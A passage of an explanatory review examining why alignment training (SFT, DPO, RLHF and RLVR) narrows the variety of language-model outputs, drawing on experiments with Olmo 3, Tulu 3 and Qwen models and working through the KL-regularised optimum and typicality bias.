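RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning on its own does little damage, because most of the RL-Zero models also improved very little, and a model that has barely changed will keep its variety. On school mathematics, their first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An LLM judge found their stories about as good as the base model's, but preferred Think's and Instruct's to the base model's 97% of the time.

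The best counterexample is the longer-trained code version. It solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, on the first attempt, far more than the base model. The mean distance between its programs was 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the base model. Quality therefore improved with no loss of diversity on this measure, although the measure also counts differences between wrong programs.

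The 93% is also an average over six models. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the version with general rewards beat the base model in 77% of comparisons, and its variety fell by half, from 0.32 to 0.16. Two other versions lost almost as much variety there without a comparable gain in quality.

### Does written-out reasoning cause the loss?

A reasoning model's answers might be alike because the reasoning leads every sample to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning block, which made the models answer at once. If the reasoning was responsible, the variety should have come back. These are the mean embedding distances for the finished Think model on some of the tasks:

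| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Contested topics | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Stories | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suppressing the reasoning restores no variety on any task, and that the loss is therefore in the model's weights. Their results support this for mathematics, programming and contested topics but contradict it for summaries, where suppressing the reasoning restored more than four fifths of the lost distance for Reddit summaries and about two thirds for news summaries.

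Much of the variety regained without reasoning was probably bad writing. The judge preferred Think's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. For Reddit posts, the rate fell from 38% to 12.5%, below the base model's 26%. The Think models had also learned to reason before answering, so an empty reasoning block puts them in an unfamiliar situation. For summaries, we can't tell from this test whether reasoning suppressed good alternatives or only prevented mistakes.

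### The same question in other model families

*The Alignment Tax* compares the base and aligned versions of a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Each version answered each of the first 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times at temperature 1. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the aligned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions for the aligned model and 1% for the base model.

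The gap looks enormous, but the method of grouping is crude. It compares the pairs of adjacent characters in two answers:

J = number of different pairs found in both answers ÷ number of different pairs found in either

Two answers go into the same group if J is at least 0.4, or if a chain of such matches connects them. For the question "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?", the answers "nothing happens" and "it is harmless" share 2 of 25 character pairs, so J is 0.08 and they count as different answers. The answers "seeds are safe" and "seeds are not safe" share 13 of 17, so J is 0.76 and they count as the same answer. Paraphrases can inflate the number of groups, as can a base model's digressions and nonsense, so a score of 9.26 out of 10 doesn't mean that the base model gave nine meaningfully different answers.

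The aligned model's answers appear less varied when grouped by meaning than by wording. Its ten answers formed a single group on 40% of the 790 questions when grouped by character pairs, and on 79% when grouped by embeddings. On 322 questions, the answers differed in wording but formed one group by embeddings.

The number of groups also depends on answer length. The experiments normally stopped each answer at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the aligned model's count from 3.02 groups to 8.30. Ten answers can form at most ten groups, so a base model could be ahead by at most 1.7 groups on those questions at 200 tokens. The test is therefore good evidence that short aligned answers repeat each other, but it doesn't reliably show how many ideas alignment removed.

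*The Alignment Tax* uses the same method to follow two other model families through their training stages. Zephyr starts from the base model Mistral-7B, and Tulu 3 from Llama-3.1-8B. The last column includes RLVR for Tulu 3 but not for Zephyr.

| Family | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

*The Alignment Tax* attributes the collapse to DPO and little of it to SFT, because the share of questions on which Zephyr's answers formed a single group rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. Those percentages are zero, three and eight of 200 questions. But SFT and DPO each reduced Zephyr's average number of groups by about the same amount.

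DPO did have a larger effect than SFT on individual token predictions. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Average entropy was 1.18 for Zephyr's base model, 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO. This fits the observation by O'Mahony and colleagues that a training step can affect token predictions and whole outputs differently.

Tulu 3 lost a little variety in SFT and regained most of it afterwards, and the final model doesn't differ significantly in variety from its base model. Scores here are so close to the measure's ceiling that it could easily miss a loss of ideas. Still, the contrast with Qwen3 on the same test suggests that the loss of variety depends heavily on the developers' training recipe.

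### Finished chatbots

Most people use far larger models than these. The companies that make those models rarely release the intermediate checkpoints, so studies of the larger models usually can't show which training stage reduced their variety.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected metaphors about time from 25 models. The metaphors fell mainly into a large group that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver, even though the models came from many developers and differed in data and training. Stage-by-stage experiments follow one model family at a time, so they can explain why a model repeats itself but don't directly explain why models from different companies give similar answers. Shared pretraining text could explain the similarity, as could SFT data written by the same few teacher models.

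In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models about 155 topics, broke the answers into individual claims about the world, and measured how varied the claims were. Newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones, while larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones. Giving a model retrieved documents to work from increased its variety. Nearly all the models offered a narrower range of claims than a basic web search on the same topics.

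## Why would training on preferences concentrate the output?

Part of the answer lies in the quantity that RLHF maximises. For one prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to the answer y, and P₀(y) the probability under the reference model, usually its SFT version. R(y) is the reward, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty:

J(P) = Σ P(y) R(y) − β × KL(P ‖ P₀)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

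KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) ÷ P₀(y)]

Both sums run over every possible answer. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and this is enough to work out which model would score highest.

### The best possible model under a KL penalty

First, put the reward and the penalty under one sum:

J(P) = −β Σ P(y) log [P(y) ÷ (P₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β))]

The product P₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Call its total Z and divide by it:

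P\*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) ÷ Z

The objective then becomes J(P) = β log Z − β × KL(P ‖ P\*). Only the divergence depends on P, and it is smallest when P equals P\*, so P\* is the optimum. Under P\*, each answer's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). DPO is based on the same formula.

Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

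P\*(a) ÷ P\*(b) = [P₀(a) ÷ P₀(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)] ÷ β)

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and they keep their old ratio, whatever β is. If their rewards differ even slightly, a small β can change the ratio enormously. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 7.4 when β is 0.05 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a β of 0.001 as commonly used, and at that value the same gap multiplies the ratio by a 44-digit number.

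Take the four jobs from the earlier worked example, and suppose that the reward model scores "judge" 0.1 higher than the other three:

| Case | Doctor | Pilot | Judge | Professor | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards, any β | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Judge 0.1 higher, β = 0.05 | 18% | 13% | 65% | 4% | 2.7 |
| Judge 0.1 higher, β = 0.01 | < 0.01% | < 0.01% | 99.98% | < 0.01% | 1.0 |

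The gap of 0.1 might reflect a real preference or an error in the reward model, and the formula magnifies it equally in either case. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could produce. The proof is correct, but it doesn't set a useful minimum for those probabilities. In the last row of the table, all four jobs have a nonzero probability, but someone who asked a hundred times would almost certainly see only one.

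A more welcome consequence of equal rewards is that training can remove bad answers without changing the proportions among good ones. Suppose the reference model puts 70% of its probability on digressions and divides the other 30% among the four jobs in the ratio 4:3:2:1. If every job gets a reward of 1 and every digression gets 0, then at a β of 0.1 the digressions shrink to about 0.01% and the jobs keep their ratio. A diversity measure that ignores quality would probably record a large loss, although only the digressions have become less likely.

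### Majorities become near-certainties

Raters often disagree, and the exponential magnifies that too. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer a to b depends only on the difference in reward:

share preferring a = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[R(a) − R(b)]))

If 60% of raters prefer answer a to answer b, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. At a β of 1, the optimal policy produces a 60% of the time, matching the raters. At a β of 0.1, it produces a 98% of the time, so the answer that 40% of raters preferred appears only 2% of the time.

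Even with a β of 1, the optimum matches the raters' split only if the reference model gives both responses equal probability. If the reference model's probability of a is 80%, the optimal probability is 86%.

Researchers call this problem preference collapse. According to *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed that the KL-regularised optimisation in RLHF tends to amplify common, majority-style responses. Preference collapse does the most harm when a model has to match the split of opinion in a population.

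### If raters prefer familiar text

So far, answers of equal quality have kept their old ratio. Zhang and colleagues argue that in practice they don't, because raters favour text that feels familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias, and use the reference model's own probabilities to measure how typical an answer is:

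R(y) = true quality of y + α × log P₀(y)

A positive α means that, of two equally good answers, the more typical one gets the higher reward. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

P\*(y) is proportional to P₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality of y ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the power γ greater than 1. If α is twice β, γ is 3. For four equally good answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the cubes are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01, and the effective number of answers falls from about 3.6 to 2.4. The least likely answer, "professor", drops from one sample in ten to one in a hundred, even if nobody thinks it is a bad answer.

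Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. They measured typicality using probabilities from two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

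They also checked four more preference datasets with five other base models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This second test is weaker because it doesn't hold correctness fixed, so the preferred responses may have been both better and more probable. Also, GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the four datasets.

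The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour probable text. It is harder to say whether this is a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the clearer one.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 on the formula's scale. The power γ is then about 1.1 when β is 0.05 and 1.6 when β is 0.01, which is roughly like lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 or 0.64. That would narrow the output noticeably, but far less than the power of 3 in the example, and the effect would be smaller for longer answers.

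### The two parts of the KL penalty

The KL penalty combines two quantities that need not have the same weight:

KL(P ‖ P₀) = −H(P) − Σ P(y) log P₀(y)

H(P) is the entropy of the new model, so the first part lowers the penalty when the model spreads its probability widely. The second part raises the penalty when the model gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues (2025) proposed separating the two parts, which Karouzos and colleagues list as a possible remedy for diversity collapse.

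The algebra shows what the separation could do. With a weight of a on the entropy and b on the second part, the same derivation as before gives an optimum proportional to

P₀(y)^(b/a) × exp(R(y)/a)

If a and b both equal β, this is the ordinary formula. If b is half of a, the formula raises the reference probabilities to the power 0.5, so four equally rewarded answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% flatten to 33%, 28%, 23% and 16%. Typicality bias has the opposite effect, exactly as if α were added to b, so a developer who knew α could cancel the bias by lowering b by α. Raising a also spreads the output, but it weakens the influence of the reward, which makes poor answers more likely as well as good ones.

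### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

A common explanation for the loss of diversity is that RLHF and RLVR use the wrong kind of KL divergence. KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so KL(P ‖ P₀), with the new model first, is called reverse KL, and KL(P₀ ‖ P) is called forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and presents alternatives to it as a neglected way to reduce diversity collapse in RLVR.

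The term comes from a textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve over one hump, because that divergence is large when the curve puts probability where the target has almost none. Minimising the forward KL stretches the curve over both humps and the gap between them.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the example depends on the bell curve, which can't have two humps. A language model can represent almost any distribution, so minimising either divergence could in principle reach the target exactly. The diversity of the output would then depend on how varied the target is. The reward, the reference model and the penalty determine the target, which for the usual penalty is P\*.

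Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one doesn't turn training into the forward-KL fit of the textbook example. It produces a different target:

P\*(y) = β × P₀(y) ÷ (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their old ratio. When "judge" scores 0.1 higher than the other jobs, its share is 65% with either penalty at a β of 0.05. At a β of 0.01, its share is 92% with the forward penalty and 99.98% with the reverse one. The forward penalty can therefore reduce the concentration, but one answer still dominates when the penalty is weak.

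Two answers with unequal rewards can both stay common only at certain values of β. GX-Chen and colleagues built a small example with two good outcomes. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The formula makes them equally likely at a β of about 0.13, and in the experiment the trained model's preference switched from one outcome to the other somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. By the formula, their probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only when β is between roughly 0.10 and 0.21. No single β could keep every pair of good answers to every prompt that close.

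### Equally correct answers can still collapse

RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward, so the optimum should keep the correct answers in the same ratio as in the base model. Preserving a lopsided ratio doesn't reduce variety, but GX-Chen and colleagues also count it as a failure, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all the high-reward answers have a high probability. By that standard, a base model that gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another has failed before any training.

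Their own experiment did reduce diversity. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each and 0 for anything else. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number across a range of β values. In most runs that number was 1, which was already more likely under the base model. The formula for the optimum doesn't explain this, since it keeps the two numbers in the same ratio as in the base model.

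The process of training can explain it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe a cycle in which the model samples its more likely correct answers more often, so training reinforces them more often and they become more likely still. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update changes an answer's score in proportion to

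P(y) × (R(y) − average reward)

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and a model gives one 30% of the time and the other 10%. Training raises the first answer's score three times as much as the second's (0.18 versus 0.06), so the gap between them grows although both are equally correct. Chance adds to the effect, because there is a 43% probability that the 10% answer never appears in eight samples, and then it gets no reinforcement.

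The KL penalty causes neither effect, since it pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise identifies the reward term as the source of the pressure to concentrate, and describes the KL term as an opposing pressure that needs careful tuning.

Chen and colleagues trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for 20 passes through the same problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Between the fifth pass and the last, its first-attempt success rate on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This narrowing fits the self-reinforcing cycle but doesn't isolate it, because the drop reflects problems for which correct answers became very rare and doesn't measure the balance among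 different correct answers.

### Narrowing without a reward

SFT can narrow a model's output even without rewards or preferences. For each token of an example answer, the training loss is −log of the probability the model gave that token. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) work through one update for four possible tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the example contains the third. The update raises the third token's score by 0.8 times the learning rate and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 times the learning rate. Similarly, if the example is "I like coffee", the update lowers the score of "tea", even though "tea" would also be a good answer. If the model trained only on that example, the loss would keep falling until "coffee" had all the probability.

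Pretraining uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but still produces a varied model, because its documents are varied. SFT data is much smaller and often contains only one answer per prompt.

Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, which has a reputation for preserving variety. It preserves the variety in the data, so a narrow dataset still produces a model with narrow output. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

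Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that SFT narrows a model's output, and they attribute this to two failures. The model learns the dominant patterns in the SFT data and neglects the rare ones, and it also forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Broader SFT data might not fix the first problem if the model ignores the rarer answers in that data. Their tests included three models that had completed only pretraining, so that earlier alignment couldn't obscure the effect of SFT.

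### How well does the theory fit the training stages?

The early losses fit the SFT account better than any theory about preferences. Olmo 3's Think line lost 62% of its variety while learning to imitate two other models, before it was trained on any preference data. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 to continue poems. Diversity, measured by embedding distance, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before DPO.

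On these figures, typicality bias can directly explain only the smaller part of the loss in diversity, though they call it a fundamental cause of mode collapse. It may also have contributed indirectly to the loss during SFT, if the models that wrote the SFT answers had already been trained on raters' preferences.

DPO narrowed the output of both models further, as the theory predicts, but it had much less effect on Think than on Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's preferred and rejected answers were both close to the answer it was already most likely to give, which would make DPO's updates small. But standard DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, however narrow the model's output is, so the simpler explanation is still that Think had little variety left to lose.

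DPO made Instruct's answers more varied on school mathematics. Typicality bias alone can't explain this, because it always sharpens the distribution. The general formula can, because variety rises when a less common answer has a higher reward and its probability moves closer to that of the most common answer.

The formula is least useful for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which had no KL penalty. Without one, any mixture of equally correct answers scores the same, however varied it is. Instruct lost much of its variety on school mathematics at this stage, as expected from the self-reinforcing cycle. But averaged over all the tasks, the changes were small, and Think became slightly more varied.

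Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty may help restore variety. Their results can't show this, because Think, Instruct and RL-Zero were all trained without it. The formula predicts the opposite when rewards differ, since a weaker penalty gives a more concentrated optimum.

Real training may also stop long before the optimum, so a model may keep most of its variety even if the objective favours almost none. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on users' requests with two standard reinforcement learning methods. The model's average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8 with one method and 15.6 with the other. The number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error, and embedding distance fell by about an eighth.

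## Was the narrowness already present in the base model?

The formulas for preference tuning give an advantage to answers that were already common before tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* makes the much stronger claim that models learn during pretraining which answers to converge on, and that alignment only reveals or amplifies this. If so, more varied SFT data or a better preference-tuning method might do little to restore variety.

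### Similarity after each training stage

The researchers began with aligned checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. They sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 for each of 100 open-ended user requests already known to produce similar answers. The table shows the average cosine similarity (1 minus the mean pairwise distance) between answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
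|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The answers were already similar after SFT. The same requests tended to get the most uniform answers from stage to stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. The researchers conclude that the later stages make answers more similar overall without changing which requests converge.

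The comparison leaves out the base models because they need special prompts to answer coherently, so it can't show whether SFT caused the similarity or the base models already had it. A similarity of 0.79 is also hard to interpret by itself because any two answers to one request share a topic. DPO mattered more for Tulu than the researchers' description of a modest shift suggests. It removed about a third of the distance that remained after SFT in both Tulu models, compared with about a seventh in the Olmo models.

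### Teaching a model one metaphor

To find out what SFT itself does, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset with no requests for metaphors, plus 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 metaphors used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the model later favoured for them.

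The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors per topic. Its most frequent images were a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied, with a compass only slightly more common than other images. On average, a topic's top image accounted for 39% of the answers. Since the fine-tuning data contained none of these images, the preference for them very probably came from pretraining.

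Next, the researchers added one metaphor per topic to the training data and trained a separate model for each kind of image. When the image was already the most frequent one, one example brought its share to 48% to 92%, depending on the topic. Images that had ranked sixth reached only 1% to 12%. Food images failed completely. One training example compared time to a sandwich, but the model never produced that comparison and still compared time to a river 48% of the time. The selected checkpoint had gone through the data 14 times, and the test used the same request as the training example, so the model had plenty of opportunity to memorise the comparison.

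The model did learn to use the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. The researchers still regard one copy as the realistic test, because aligned models converge on many answers that never appear in their SFT data. That is a good argument for the river metaphor, but developers train on millions of examples, often written by a few teacher models, and an answer that one teacher often gives could easily appear in thousands of them. The experiment shows that an unlikely answer takes more examples to teach than a likely one, but not that SFT can't introduce convergence.

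The food metaphors may also have made the most common images less frequent. The main experiments trained only a small set of added weights, so the researchers repeated some experiments while training all the model's weights. In these repeats, one food metaphor per topic reduced the photograph's share from 79% to 32% and the river's from 57% to 39%, although no answer used the food images. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of the reduction. Still, the result fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that diversifying SFT data might not directly solve the problem.

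### Prompting a base model to converge

The researchers also tested base models directly, using Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. Their simplest prompt introduced a metaphor about the topic and left the sentence unfinished. With this prompt, Llama's metaphors for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. For nostalgia, they included "a form of schizophrenia" and the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen.

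Adding "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt made the answers much more conventional. Nostalgia became a time machine, a warm blanket or a ghost. These were the most frequent images with the assistant-style opening:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
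| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

These results show that a base model can converge without alignment training. But the topic of time is an extreme case. Llama's 87% for the river is the highest figure in the table, while the top image for the other four topics averages 34%.

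The most frequent image can also change during alignment. The base Llama model's top image was a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and light for hope. After the researchers' SFT, the top images were a photograph, a map and a compass. The base Olmo model usually called time a thief, but the published sample answers from its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints all call it a river. The researchers suggest that a base model has several strong associations, and that the prompt or the SFT data determines which one appears. This is plausible, but it would mean that alignment selects one of these associations rather than only revealing an existing preference.

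Pretraining data may also contain text from aligned models. Olmo 3's midtraining included instructions, and the researchers suspect that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because it had seen more text of this kind. Some of the narrowness in recent base models could therefore come from older chatbots. Imitating an assistant's style can't explain all of it, though, because ordinary examples have a similar effect. When the prompt contained three well-known metaphors as examples and no assistant-style opening, the base Llama model chose a river 82% of the time and a thief 17%.

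The choice of examples greatly affected the answers. When the examples were three less conventional metaphors, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, the river's share fell to 27% and the thief's to 2%. The other 71% of answers used 26 different images, none with a share above 16%. With one common, one less common and one implausible example, the river's share was 64%.

### Uncertainty about what to write

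A list of clichés usually continues with another cliché, and a list of unusual metaphors with another unusual one. A base model's prediction therefore depends on what kind of text the prompt appears to come from. If c stands for the kind of text, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

The sum runs over all the kinds of text that could contain the prompt. Suppose a request for a metaphor about time is equally likely to appear in a chatbot conversation, a poem, an exam paper or a forum, and the model would answer with a river 87% of the time in the chatbot conversation and 10% of the time in each of the others. Overall, it would answer with a river 29% of the time. Training that only raised the model's probability of being in a chatbot conversation to 100% would raise this to 87%, even though the rates within each kind of text hadn't changed.

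The same division applies to entropy:

total entropy = average entropy within each kind of text + information the answer gives about the kind of text

Within-prompt diversity measures include both parts. The exam questions and role-playing notes that the base Llama-3-8B produced belong largely to the second part, which reflects uncertainty about what to write rather than a wide range of answers to the request. A base model's diversity score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

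Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found the same sensitivity at the level of tokens. They measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices a model has for each next token:

B = exp(H ÷ N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens. If a model always chose among three equally likely tokens, B would be 3. Across Llama 2 and Llama 3, alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of an aligned model, the base models' branching factor fell quickly too. They suggest that alignment mainly steers a model towards words like "Sure", which lead into narrow continuations that the base model already had.

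The branching factor also usually fell as an answer got longer, in both base and aligned models. Each token limits what can sensibly follow, so some narrowing happens even without alignment.

### Chat templates

Aligned models are sensitive to the prompt format too. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five aligned models the same requests both inside the usual chat template and as bare instructions. Across nine tasks, the bare instruction produced more diverse answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. For example, when Llama 3 8B completed short stories from the ROCStories dataset, the mean embedding distance was 0.38 with the bare instruction and 0.19 with the template.

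The template's special markers account for only some of the narrowing. Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless ones, and in another version used only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Answers were still less varied with either version than with the bare instruction. Anything that makes the prompt look like a dialogue seems to narrow the output.

All the models in these tests had already learned to answer in a dialogue format, so the results don't show that a template would narrow a base model. They do show that an aligned model can produce more variety than people usually see, although some of the extra variety comes from bad answers. In one experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a template. Removing the template at test time reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 39% to 24%, and a reward model also rated its answers to everyday requests lower.

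Training without a template worked better. A version of the same model trained on plain instructions scored 44% on school mathematics and did better on the everyday requests than the version with the template. Its average diversity over the six tasks scored by embedding distance was 0.51, compared with 0.42 for the template version and 0.52 when the template was missing only at test time. On two short-story tasks, however, it was only slightly more varied than the model trained and tested with the template. Still, a 3-billion-parameter model kept most of the extra variety without the same loss of accuracy, which suggests that a fixed dialogue format causes some avoidable narrowing.

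### Can a prompt replace alignment?

If alignment only selects behaviour that a base model already has, a good enough prompt should be able to do the same. Lake and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Their first prompt contained general instructions and three example questions with human-written answers. They then replaced those answers with the aligned model's, and in some versions chose examples similar to the new question. The strongest prompt also included a summary of the aligned model's answer to that question.

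For each question, the researchers drew five answers from the base model and compared them with one from the aligned model. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers had in common. Their baseline was the average similarity between the aligned model's own answers.

With summaries in the prompt, the base Llama model's closest answer scored 0.33 on a set of open-ended questions, close to the yardstick of 0.34. On controversial yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.31, against a yardstick of 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures a useful part of the base model's behaviour without extending it.

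The test favored the base model because it was given a summary of the target answer, which contains much of the content, and was scored on the best of five attempts rather than the average. On the yes-or-no questions, the average base-model answer scored 0.25. The results show that a base model can write like its aligned version with enough help, but not that it would choose the same content without help.

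The similarity among the prompted base model's own answers is more relevant to diversity, because a higher score means that the answers repeat each other more. These are the average scores:

| Llama 2 version and prompt | Yes-or-no questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, question only | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Base, three examples by people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Chat version | 0.36 | 0.34 |

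Adding three examples to the prompt closed about a third of the gap on the yes-or-no questions and a little over half on the open-ended ones. GPT-4 also rated the answers as much more helpful. These fractions only roughly show how much of the gap comes from the prompt, because the examples also made the answers longer, and length affects word overlap. A substantial difference still remained between the prompted base model and the chat model.

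### The same prompt with different weights

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, separated the effects of prompt and weights more cleanly. They took 53 story ideas from Reddit, each with 50 human-written stories, and kept the first 20 tokens of every story. Base and aligned models from five families then continued these openings, using the same prompt. The openings gave both kinds of model equally varied starting points and made clear that the text was a story.

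The aligned models were still less diverse in every model family and on every measure that compared stories written from the same idea. Putting the request in a chat template usually reduced diversity further. So the prompt format matters, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. A base model could still drift away from the story, but this should be much less likely than with a bare request.

Alignment can also make models depend on particular wording in a way that base models do not. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions under small restrictions, such as using no commas or avoiding the word "the". According to LLM judges, the restrictions made answers from Qwen 2.5 7B's aligned version 48% less comprehensive on average, while answers from its base version became slightly more comprehensive. Forbidding only conversational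 openings such as "Certainly!" made the aligned version's answers 40% less comprehensive. The study measured the quality of answers, not their variety, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment only reveals what was already in the base model.

### How much can the training data change?

The Olmo 3 experiments suggest that post-training data has a major influence on output diversity. On the median task, Instruct regained 40% of the diversity that Think's SFT had removed, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Instruct's broader SFT data. Think and Instruct had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain the difference between them.

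This comparison also avoids the problem of how to prompt a base model, because both models had been through SFT. The percentages of variety lost since pretraining are less certain, because they could depend on the prompt. If an assistant-style opening had made the Olmo 3 base model's answers more alike, the measured losses would have been smaller.

The two sets of findings are compatible if pretraining makes some answers much easier to converge on than others, and post-training data affects which of them a model settles on and how strongly. The metaphor experiments also used far less data, adding one to seven copies of an example to about a thousand others, whereas Instruct's SFT used millions of examples. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* acknowledges that it didn't test broad changes to the SFT data.

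The Olmo 3 results count against the stronger claim that changing the data won't help. But they don't show that SFT added new ideas, because the variety Instruct regained might consist of answers the base model could already give. Embedding distances can't settle this, so someone would have to identify the ideas in Instruct's answers and check how often the base model produces the same ones when a prompt makes the task equally clear.

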